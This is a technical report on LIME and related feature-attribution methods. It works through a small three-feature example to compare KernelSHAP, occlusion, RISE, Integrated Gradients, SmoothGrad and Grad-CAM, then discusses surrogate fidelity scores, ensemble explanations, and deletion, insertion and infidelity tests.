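# Combining LIME with other explanation methods: what fidelity means for an ensemble and whether it improves

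## What do LIME and the other attribution methods compute?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that had cited it by January 2025 in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). LIME is one of several attribution methods, which score the parts of an input by how much each contributed to the model's output. Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, so researchers have combined them, hoping that the combination describes the model more accurately than any single method.

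### Black boxes and attributions

A linear model needs no separate explanation because its output is a weighted sum of the input features, so the weights already show what each feature did. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe deep neural networks as black boxes, which map inputs directly to predictions with no information about how the decision came about. This report calls the black box f. LIME explains one prediction of a trained model at a time and needs only the outputs of f on a set of test inputs. The drawback of working from outside the model is that, as Mumuni and Mumuni note, an explanation made after the fact may not follow the model's true rationale.

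An attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that a contribution only makes sense as a comparison, because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Attribution methods therefore need a baseline value to stand in for an absent feature, such as black for a pixel or zero for a number in a table.

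A very small model makes the differences between methods visible. It has three features, z1, z2 and z3, each either present (1) or absent (0), and its formula is

f = 4·z1 + 2·z2·z3

The model f has three binary features and outputs 0 when none is present. Feature 1 adds 4 on its own, while features 2 and 3 add 2 only when both are present. The prediction to explain is f(1,1,1) = 6. There are only eight possible inputs, so a reader can check every attribution by hand.

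### LIME step by step

LIME first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise. These are words in text, columns in a table, and superpixels in an image. Superpixels are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. LIME's image code finds them with the quickshift algorithm, which groups pixels by both colour and position.

LIME next generates masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that mark which parts of the input to keep. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the image code makes 1,000 masks by default and sets each superpixel's entry to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Where the entry is 0, the code replaces the superpixel with its own mean colour, or with a fixed colour if the user prefers. For text, LIME deletes the word or replaces it with a placeholder, and for tables it draws a substitute value. The choice of substitute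 affects the scores. For example, a patch of plain blue sky hardly changes when its mean colour replaces it, so its score can be near zero even if the model relies on it.

LIME then runs f on every altered copy, records the outputs, and weights each copy by how close it is to the original. In the original paper the weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The image code uses a similar weight, with a distance that depends only on how many superpixels are switched off.

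The last calculation fits a simple model g, the surrogate, to these weighted samples. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one objective:

explanation = argmin over g of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here π is the closeness weighting and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near the input:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In the sum, z′ is a mask and z is the altered input that the mask produces. For a linear g, the original paper allows at most K non-zero coefficients. Its method first picks K features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares. The image code instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any. With 1,000 samples, the shrinkage is so slight that Garreau and Mardaoui set it to zero in their analysis.

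The coefficients of g are the attribution. Each one is in the units of f's output and estimates how much the output rises when its part goes from absent to present. For images, the software usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. Separate scores measure how closely g tracks f.

The three-feature model has only eight masks, so sampling is unnecessary. If all eight get equal weight, a feature's least-squares coefficient is the mean output with the feature present minus the mean output with it absent. This is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 for feature 1 and 3 − 2 = 1 for each of features 2 and 3, so equal-weight LIME gives (4, 1, 1).

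Equal weighting is a simplification. With the image code's default weights, the same eight masks give roughly (4.02, 1.54, 1.54), because copies with only one feature missing count for more. On a real image with around a hundred superpixels, equal weighting changes the result much less, since nearly every random mask switches off about half of the superpixels and the weights are therefore similar. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is lit. When the shape was spread over p superpixels, each got a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), the same value that equal weighting gives.

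### The other methods

**KernelSHAP** is the same regression with a different weighting and no penalty. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) give a mask that keeps s of d features the weight (d − 1) / (C(d,s) · s · (d − s)), where C(d,s) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, so the surrogate has to match f exactly at both. They proved that the resulting coefficients are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. In the small model, adding feature 2 changes the output by 0 in the half of the orders where it comes before feature 3 and by 2 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 1. The full attribution is (4, 1, 1). Shapley values are in units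 of output and always sum to the difference between the prediction and the output with every feature absent, here 6 − 0.

**Occlusion** removes one feature, or one patch of an image, at a time and records the drop in output. It runs f once per feature and once on the original input. Removing feature 1 lowers the small model's output from 6 to 2, and removing either of the others lowers it to 4. The attribution is (4, 2, 2), again in units of output.

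**RISE** uses random masks as LIME does but doesn't fit a model to the results. A feature's score is the average output over the masks that keep it. In the small model, the scores are (4.5, 3, 3). They are levels of output rather than changes in it, so they are better for ranking features than for measuring their effects.

**Integrated Gradients** needs the derivatives of f, so it works only on models that provide them. A plain derivative can miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat: on the flat part the derivative is zero, although the feature produced the entire output. Their remedy is to move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and average the derivatives met on the way:

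IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If the features of the small model can take values between 0 and 1, the derivative for feature 2 at a fraction α of the way from x′ to x is 2α. Its average along the path is 1, and the scores for the three features are (4, 1, 1). They are in the units of the model's output and sum to f(x) − f(x′).

**SmoothGrad** adds random noise to the input many times and averages the derivatives at these nearby points. The result is a slope, in units of output per unit of input, so it changes if brightness is measured from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the signed version is exactly the derivative of a blurred copy of f, while the common version with absolute values is not the derivative of any such copy. On the small model, the signed version gives (4, 2, 2), which matches occlusion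 only because every feature goes from 0 to 1 and f is linear in each one.

**Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids showing where in the picture some pattern occurs. It takes the derivative of a class score with respect to each grid in the last such layer and averages it into one weight per grid. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. For the networks in the paper, this gives a 14×14 map, which is stretched over the image. The map's values are nominally in units of class score, but they do not sum to the score or to any change in it, so users read them as relative importance. Grad-CAM does not apply to the three-feature model, which has no grids.

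| Method | Scores on the small model | Sum | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | (4, 1, 1) | 6 | change in output |
| KernelSHAP | (4, 1, 1) | 6 | change in output |
| Integrated Gradients from (0,0,0) | (4, 1, 1) | 6 | change in output |
| Occlusion | (4, 2, 2) | 8 | change in output |
| SmoothGrad, with signs | (4, 2, 2) | 8 | output per unit of input |
| RISE | (4.5, 3, 3) | 10.5 | level of output |
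| Grad-CAM | none | none | relative heat on a coarse map |

### Why the scores differ

All the methods that measure a change give feature 1 a score of 4. They differ in how they score the interaction between features 2 and 3, which adds 2 to the prediction. When occlusion removes feature 2, the prediction drops by 2. When it puts feature 2 back and removes feature 3, the prediction drops by 2 again. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one feature, but the interaction is counted twice, so the scores sum to 8 for a prediction of 6.

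Shapley values divide the interaction's 2 equally between features 2 and 3, so the scores add up to the correct total, but no single experiment on this model changes the output by 1. Removing feature 2 lowers the output by 2 if feature 3 is present and has no effect if it is absent, and the score of 1 is the average of those two cases. Adding each feature alone to an empty input gives (4, 0, 0), which leaves out the interaction.

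*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that LIME's regression, without the penalty, produces all these answers if only the weights on the masks change. Equal weights give the Banzhaf values, which are similar to the Shapley values but average over sets of features instead of the orders in which features are added. KernelSHAP's weights give the Shapley values. Putting all the weight on masks with at most one feature missing gives occlusion. In the small model, that leaves four masks and four unknowns, and the surrogate −2 + 4·z1 + 2·z2 + 2·z3 fits all four masks exactly. On the empty input, it gives −2, while f gives 0. So (4, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) are both correct least-squares answers, for different neighbourhoods of the same input.

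*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the idea to methods that use derivatives. It shows that LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all fit a linear model to f, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and the error they minimise. The error compares either the outputs of f and the linear model or their slopes. Grad-CAM does not fit this scheme.

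The agreement between equal-weight LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients in the table is partly coincidental. If three features had to be present together to produce an output of 1, equal-weight LIME would give each feature 1/4, Shapley values would give each 1/3, and occlusion would give each 1. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ. The function is min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, explained at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 from a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

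The choice of baseline can also change how credit is divided among the features, as Sarpong and Commey find for a product of two features. In the small model, if Integrated Gradients starts from (0,1,0) instead of (0,0,0), feature 2 doesn't change along the path, so it gets no credit and the attribution becomes (4, 0, 2). The sum is still 6 because f is 0 at both baselines.

### Ways to combine methods

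An ensemble explanation combines the attributions of several methods, its members, into one. The simplest kind averages the scores, so LIME's (4, 1, 1) and occlusion's (4, 2, 2) become (4, 1.5, 1.5). These scores can be averaged directly only because both are in units of output. Averaging LIME with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM requires first putting the scores on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects how much each member counts. Another approach multiplies the scores. Guided Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, stretches the coarse Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a detailed map from guided backpropagation, a method that alters how derivatives flow back through the network.

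Another kind keeps only each method's ranking of the features and combines the rankings by vote. This avoids the problem with units but discards the sizes of the scores. In the small model, every method in the table that gives scores ranks feature 1 first and the other two equal, so the vote would be unanimous and would hide the disagreement over the interaction.

One method's result can also be used inside another's fit. In LIME, for example, a Grad-CAM map could determine which superpixels to mask, or the penalty Ω could pull the coefficients towards another method's scores instead of towards zero. With equal weights and a penalty that pulls towards occlusion's scores of (4, 2, 2), the coefficients of features 2 and 3 rise from 1 towards 2 as the penalty gets stronger. KernelSHAP is a looser case. Lundberg and Lee describe it as linear LIME plus Shapley values, but it combines two theories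 in a single calculation rather than merging two finished attributions.

The remaining kind fits the members' weights to a target. With weight w on LIME and 1 − w on occlusion, the combined attribution for the small model is (4, 2 − w, 2 − w), and an optimiser looks for the w that scores best against the target. The best w is 0 if the target is the drop from removing one feature at a time, and 1 if it is the drop from removing all three at once. The target could also be outlines that people drew around the objects in the images, but then the weights would be chosen to match the outlines rather than to describe the model accurately.

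### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation represents what the black box does. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for local fidelity, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input being explained but allows it to fail further away. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

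An explanation can be informative because it looks absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data. An explanation that highlighted religious words would have looked more sensible but hidden this fault.

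An explanation can match human judgement and still misdescribe the model. A common test checks whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a box that a person drew around the object. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can score perfectly on this test and still be unfaithful if the model relies on something outside the box. Studies that ask users which explanation they prefer or trust have the same limit. Lundberg and Lee reported that SHAP values agree better with human intuition than rival methods do, which is evidence about plausibility.

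Guided Grad-CAM is an example of how the confusion can enter a combination. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its sharp maps helped people tell classes apart and pick the better of two networks. But the sharpness comes from guided backpropagation. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which guided backpropagation produced much the same map after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers.

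## How is a LIME surrogate scored against the black box?

Surrogate fidelity is how closely the outputs of the surrogate g match those of the black box f near one input. To produce an explanation, LIME generates altered copies of the input, weights them and runs f on each one, so a user can run g on the same copies and compare the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of fidelity, because a linear surrogate may fit badly where f is strongly non-linear. Later papers use several fidelity scores, which can give conflicting results for the same surrogate.

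### Four ways to compare the outputs

The most direct score is the weighted squared error L, which LIME minimises over the samples it uses to fit g. Dividing L by the total weight gives an average that doesn't grow with the number of samples. *Green LIME* (2025), which deals with small sampling budgets, proposes computing this normalised error on a test set, with the same kernel and width as the explanation. It also proposes a weighted correlation between the outputs of f and g. A correlation ignores constant offsets, so g could be wrong by the same amount everywhere and still score 1.

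RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in the same units as f's output. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, an RMSE of 0.1 means the surrogate and f typically differ by about ten percentage points. RMSE can be computed on the samples used to fit the surrogate or on fresh ones. Weights are unnecessary if the fresh samples already cluster around the input.

R² divides the error by the spread of f's own outputs:

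R² = 1 − Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π(z)·(f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted mean output of f. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explain in *s-LIME* that an R² of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than the best constant, and a negative value is worse than that constant. Most users compute R² on the fitting samples, as *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) does for each prediction of an energy system. A least-squares fit with an intercept can't score below 0 on those samples, but it can on fresh samples or under different weights.

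Label agreement measures only whether the black box f and the surrogate g predict the same class. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, measure it over a sampled neighbourhood with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false positives. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, measure it only at the explained inputs and also report a "score fidelity" of 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|. Label agreement and score fidelity can differ near a class boundary. If f outputs 0.55, g outputs 0.45 and the boundary is 0.5, the score fidelity is 0.9 but the labels are opposite. In Qureshi and colleagues' tests on a random forest, LIME had lower fidelity than a version of SHAP made for tree models, which reproduced the forest's scores exactly.

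### Scoring the three-feature model

With equal weights on all eight masks, LIME's surrogate for f = 4·z1 + 2·z2·z3 is

g = −0.5 + 4·z1 + z2 + z3

The surrogate g is 0.5 too low when features 2 and 3 are both present or both absent, and 0.5 too high when only one of them is present. The squared error is therefore 0.25 on every mask, and the RMSE is 0.5. The outputs of f have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 4.75, so R² is 1 − 0.25/4.75 = 0.947. At the explained input, g predicts 5.5 where f gives 6.

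Feature 1 accounts for most of the high R² of 0.947. If f were only 2·z2·z3, the surrogate would make exactly the same errors, but the variance of f would fall to 0.75 and R² to 0.667. A single strong linear feature can therefore raise R² for the whole explanation without the surrogate fitting the other features any better.

Label agreement depends just as much on where the class boundary lies. If outputs above 3 count as positive, f and g agree on all eight masks. If the boundary is 5.75, they agree on seven and disagree on the input being explained. That input is the only positive case, and g misses it, so F1 is 0.

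KernelSHAP and occlusion also correspond to linear surrogates, so the same eight masks can score them:

| Surrogate | Mean squared error | R² | Output at (1,1,1), where f gives 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights: −0.5 + 4·z1 + z2 + z3 | 0.25 | 0.947 | 5.5 |
| KernelSHAP: 4·z1 + z2 + z3 | 0.50 | 0.895 | 6 |
| Occlusion: −2 + 4·z1 + 2·z2 + 2·z3 | 1.00 | 0.789 | 6 |

LIME has the lowest error because its least-squares fit minimises that error. It is also the only one of the three whose surrogate doesn't match the black box's prediction for the instance being explained. LIME and KernelSHAP give the same attribution, (4, 1, 1), and their R² values differ only because their intercepts differ. Surrogate fidelity scores the whole function g, including the intercept, whereas deletion, insertion and infidelity tests score the attribution.

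Amparore and colleagues found a similar split on real data. They used four of ten features to explain a random forest's prediction of 0.72 for frequent caffeine use. Over the neighbourhood, LIME had an F1 of 0.762 and SHAP had 0.375. At the explained input, where a score of 1 is an exact match, SHAP scored 0.949 and LIME averaged 0.78. With all ten features, SHAP's total would have matched the prediction of 0.72 exactly, but keeping only four lowered it to 0.67. They warn that the neighbourhood score favours LIME-like methods because it measures what LIME optimises.

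### Fitting samples and fresh samples

A surrogate tends to score higher on the samples that determined its coefficients. The occlusion surrogate in the table is an extreme case, with an R² of 1 on the four masks that determine it and 0.789 on all eight.

Larger samples reduce the advantage without removing it. Suppose an image has 150 superpixels and LIME uses 1,200 equally weighted masks. If the outputs were random numbers unrelated to the masks, ordinary least squares would still reach an R² of about 0.125 on average (150/1,199). Unequal weights make the effect larger because they reduce the effective number of masks, while a ridge penalty makes it smaller. Scoring the surrogate on fresh masks from the same neighbourhood would reveal the problem, but would require more runs of f.

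### What moves the score

Kernel width is the σ in LIME's closeness weighting, and for the small model its effect has a simple formula. Suppose each missing feature multiplies a mask's weight by exp(−1/σ²). Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, prove that this weighting is equivalent to drawing unweighted masks that keep each feature independently with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). The best linear surrogate is then

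g = −2p² + 4·z1 + 2p·z2 + 2p·z3

and its mean squared error is 4p²(1 − p)². A very wide kernel has p = 0.5, which gives back the equal-weight surrogate. A width of 0.675 has p = 0.9. The coefficients become (4, 1.8, 1.8), the error drops to 0.032 and R² rises to 0.984. The fit is better, but it is a fit to different masks, and the attribution has moved most of the way from (4, 1, 1) to occlusion's (4, 2, 2). The higher R² doesn't make (4, 1, 1) a worse description of what happens when several features go missing.

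*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) found the same rise in R² on a smooth curve with one input variable. Widening the kernel lowered R², because a straight line fits a long stretch of a curve less well than a short one, but it also made the coefficients more stable from run to run. The method lets the user set a target R², such as 0.9, and then searches for the widest kernel that meets it. The paper applied it to a model of death risk trained on medical records with 79 features. Going from 65 to 66 years of age raised one person's predicted risk by 3.56 points, while going from 49 to 50 raised another's by 0.79.

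Narrowing the kernel eventually ruins the fit. When Gaudel and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest trained on a wine dataset, every coefficient was zero at a kernel width of 0.1, because nearly all the weight was on the explained input and a single point can't determine a slope. R² never passed 0.6 at any of the widths they plotted for two wines.

The ridge penalty makes the problem worse. When the weights are tiny, the weighted errors add little to the loss, so the fit minimizes the loss mainly by shrinking the coefficients towards zero. Visani and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the penalty, arguing that the outputs of f contain no noise to smooth out. The penalty is mostly harmless when the kernel is wide. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) reports that, with the default penalty and 5,000 samples, the fit was indistinguishable from ordinary least squares.

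How serious this is for images depends on how distance is measured. Tan and colleagues use a distance that grows with the number of missing superpixels. They calculate that, with 20 superpixels and a kernel width of 0.25, a half-masked image has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. On their sample image, R² was close to zero, and two runs with different random seeds gave explanations with an overlap below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with 16,384 samples. The image code that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed uses a cosine distance, which never exceeds 1, so a half-masked image keeps a weight of about 0.5 at the same width. A width of 0.25 is therefore narrow enough to cause near-zero weights only with some distance measures.

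*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data. R² alone isn't enough to choose it, because changing the width also changes the samples on which R² is measured.

More samples make the coefficients steadier and bring the scores on fitting and fresh samples closer together. But a linear model still can't express an interaction, so the small model's R² stays at 0.947 even though the fit uses every possible mask. Where the samples fall can matter more than their number. Tan and colleagues show that drawing copies close to the input gives the same answer as reweighting distant ones, with far fewer samples.

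Sparsity shortens the explanation but lowers the score. If LIME may keep only two features of the small model, the best surrogate is 4·z1 + z2 or 4·z1 + z3. Either one has an R² of 0.895 and predicts 5 for the explained input. With only one feature, the surrogate is 0.5 + 4·z1, which has an R² of 0.842 and predicts 4.5.

The choice of superpixels can make the score misleading. Suppose features 2 and 3 are neighbouring patches and the segmentation merges them into one. The masks now switch both on or off together, so f is exactly linear in the two remaining features, R² is 1 and the attribution is (4, 2). The fit is perfect only because the masks never separate the two patches. Some behaviour can't be explained by the presence or absence of patches under any segmentation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro.

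The remaining error comes from curvature and interactions. Adding a term for z2·z3 would give the small model's surrogate an R² of 1. But the surrogate would no longer give one score per feature, and someone would still have to decide how to split the interaction's 2 points between features 2 and 3. Knab and colleagues list overly simple surrogates, badly placed samples and inadequate feature representations as causes of poor fidelity.

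### The 2016 test: recovering known features

The original LIME paper tested fidelity on classifiers that people can read directly, so the researchers knew which words each prediction used. It did not use R². Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, with 1,600 training reviews and 400 test reviews in each dataset. They limited both kinds of classifier to using at most ten words for any one review.

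They then treated the classifiers as black boxes, had each explanation method select ten words, and measured what fraction of the words the classifier actually used were among them. LIME recovered more than 90% for both classifiers on both datasets. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

Unlike R² on a real black box, this test compares the explanation with a known right answer. It is also an easy case for LIME, because the classifiers are as sparse as the explanations. The test only measures recall. It doesn't check the sizes of the coefficients, and if a classifier used six words, the four wrong words in a list of ten wouldn't lower the score.

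### HF-LIME against LIME and LEMON

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) scores the outputs on fresh samples. It introduces HF-LIME, which changes two parts of LIME. HF-LIME draws samples directly from a ball around the input instead of drawing them widely and reweighting them. It also replaces the linear surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a sum of functions that are each zero up to some threshold and then rise in a straight line. LEMON, an earlier variant of LIME, uses the same ball sampling with a linear surrogate, so comparing all three methods shows roughly how much each change contributes.

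Shrestha and colleagues compared LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on five tabular datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver patients) and three classifiers (naive Bayes, a random forest of 200 trees and a neural network with three hidden layers). For each of six kernel widths, they drew 50,000 new samples around each input and computed the RMSE between the classifier's probabilities and the surrogate's. On average, LEMON's RMSE was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. HF-LIME's error was significantly lower than that of the other two methods on every dataset and classifier (one-tailed paired t-tests, p < 0.05).

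The averages don't hold in every setting: of the 90 combinations of dataset, classifier and width, LEMON and HF-LIME tied to three decimals in five, and LEMON had the lower error in two. Both of those two used the neural network, and one was at LIME's default width on breast cancer, where LEMON scored 0.228 and HF-LIME 0.287. A one-tailed test for an improvement can't detect a difference in the opposite direction.

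The gap to LIME also needs careful interpretation. In the same breast cancer setting, LIME's RMSE was 0.985, although the outputs are probabilities and always guessing 0.5 would give an RMSE of at most 0.5. LIME's RMSE is also above 0.5 in several other wide-kernel settings. The likely reason is that LIME's surrogate is extrapolating. The test ball grows with the kernel width and reaches regions where LIME had few samples, and a linear surrogate can predict values there that are below 0 or above 1. LEMON and HF-LIME train on samples from the same kind of ball that the test uses.

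HF-LIME and LEMON sample in the same way, so comparing them gives better evidence about the surrogate itself. With the random forest on the diabetes data at a width of 0.1, the RMSE was 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. So even close to the input, hinges reduced the error further than better sampling alone. But the RMSE measures the error of the fitted splines, not of the attributions. To produce an attribution, HF-LIME still has to combine the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature, and the study doesn't test that step.

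### Reporting the fit for each image

An average over a dataset can hide a poor fit in an individual explanation. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured the fit for every image they explained. They used six pretrained image networks to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures would seem to people, and trained ten variants of each network. For LIME, they split each picture into at most 150 superpixels and made 1,200 masks that kept each superpixel with probability 0.7. They replaced the removed superpixels with the picture's mean colour, fitted a ridge regression and computed its locality-weighted R². They don't describe a separate set of masks for scoring, so the R² values may be somewhat too high.

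The surrogates' mean R² ranged from 0.44 for the networks they fit worst to 0.60 for those they fit best, and individual explanations ranged from 0.205 to 0.820. At 0.44, a surrogate leaves more than half of the variation in the network's output unexplained. Re Depaolini and Hasson reason that the coefficients of a poor surrogate "cannot be treated as explanations", so they read their LIME maps with caution, as support for the Grad-CAM and direct masking results.

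Repeatable maps did not indicate a good fit. For ResNet152, the LIME maps of the ten variants had an average correlation of 0.86 with one another, but the mean R² was only 0.44. VGG16 had nearly the same correlation, 0.85, with an R² of 0.60.

The researchers also averaged the predictions of all 60 networks and ran LIME on this combined predictor, which raised R² to between 0.6 and 0.7. Despite this moderately good R², the LIME maps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by sliding square masks over the picture and recording the change in the combined prediction. The researchers concluded that LIME was not a viable substitute for the slower masking method, which took several hours per image. Some disagreement is expected even if both methods are accurate, because they hide regions of different shapes and sizes.

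### Outside the neighbourhood

All these scores depend on a choice of altered inputs, and for images those inputs are not very close to the original. Tan and colleagues found that the distance between ImageNet pictures and their LIME samples was about 0.7 times the length of the original picture's pixel vector. Blacking out half of a uniformly bright picture gives the same figure, since the square root of one half is 0.71. A kernel can give such distant samples less weight, but it can't add closer ones.

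A high R² on masks also doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate for partial changes to a feature. Suppose the small model's features can take any value between 0 and 1, and compare f with a second model, 4·z1¹⁰ + 2·z2·z3. The two models give identical outputs on all eight masks, so LIME gives them the same surrogate, attribution and R² of 0.947. Yet when feature 1 drops from 1 to 0.5, f's output falls by 2 and the second model's falls by almost 4. A surrogate used to predict the effect of a dimmer patch or a slightly lower blood pressure has to be scored on inputs with that kind of change.

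## What does fidelity mean for a combined explanation?

Grad-CAM produces only an attribution map, and averaging several methods' maps produces only another map, so neither provides a surrogate model to compare with the black box. Researchers therefore test an ensemble's fidelity by altering the input, recording how the black box's output changes and comparing that change with the attributions.

Fidelity tests use attribution scores in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the same scores can be used to predict how much the output will change, to rank the features, or to select the important ones. The average of two methods' scores may predict changes better than either method alone and still rank the features in the same order.

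### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as a mean squared error. If I is the amount subtracted from each feature, the infidelity of an attribution φ is

infidelity(φ) = E[ ( Σᵢ Iᵢ·φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

E is the average over random alterations. The sum is the change the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that actually occurs. In the small model f = 4·z1 + 2·z2·z3, removing a feature subtracts 1 from it, so the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' scores. LIME's scores of (4, 1, 1) predict a drop of 5 when features 1 and 2 are removed. The actual drop is 6, so the squared error for that removal is 1.

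When features aren't just 0 or 1, the formula has to multiply a score by the change in the feature if the score is a slope, but not if it is already a change in output. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of score separately, but an ensemble of SmoothGrad and LIME mixes them. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) avoids the multiplication by using masks of zeros and ones. The predicted change is then the sum of the scores in the removed region, whatever their original units.

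The infidelity formula doesn't specify how to alter the input. A study can move features to one baseline, several baselines or a noisy one, and the choice largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that occlusion is optimal when features are removed one at a time, and that Shapley values are optimal when removals follow KernelSHAP's weights. The same weights make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. If the test only removes all features at once, any attribution whose total equals the change in the model's output gets a perfect score. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares because neighboring pixels supply most of the information in a single missing pixel. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the study also reports how it removed features.

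Yeh and colleagues also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They trained two networks on pictures that had an animal in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied only on the animal and the other only on the caption, and 16 people used explanations to guess which one a network relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The test favoured the infidelity-minimising explanation, because the alterations used in its infidelity score removed exactly the left or right half of the picture.

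Faithfulness correlation compares the same two quantities but measures only whether they rise and fall together. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a subset size, draw random subsets S of that size, and compute

faithfulness(φ) = corr over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x∖S) )

Here x∖S is the input with the features in S set to their baseline values. A score of 1 means that the predicted and actual changes lie exactly on a rising line. Multiplying every feature's attribution by 10 doesn't change the score. Adding 1 to every attribution doesn't change it either, because the subsets are all the same size, so their sums rise by the same amount.

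On the small model, LIME, occlusion and their average all have a faithfulness correlation of 1, whether the test removes one feature at a time or two. This is because features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so each size gives only two distinct results, and a line passes through any two points. Pooling all eight subsets gives correlations of 0.973 for LIME, 0.963 for the average and 0.937 for occlusion. On real images, the test can only sample the possible subsets, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

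### Deletion, insertion and IROF

Deletion removes features from the input in order of importance, and insertion adds them to an empty input in the same order. If S_k is the set of the k highest-scoring features out of d, then

deletion(φ) = area under f(x∖S_k) plotted against k/d

insertion(φ) = area under f(only S_k present) plotted against k/d

A good attribution makes the output collapse early in deletion and recover early in insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. When f outputs a probability, both scores lie between 0 and 1. Most studies change every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some stop after changing 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. Scores with different stopping points aren't comparable.

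*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced both tests under these names and used a different fill for each. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture, because on a plain canvas the classifier could mistake an oval patch of restored pixels for a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because deletion starts from the original image and so tests the black box on inputs close to the one being explained, while insertion starts far from it.

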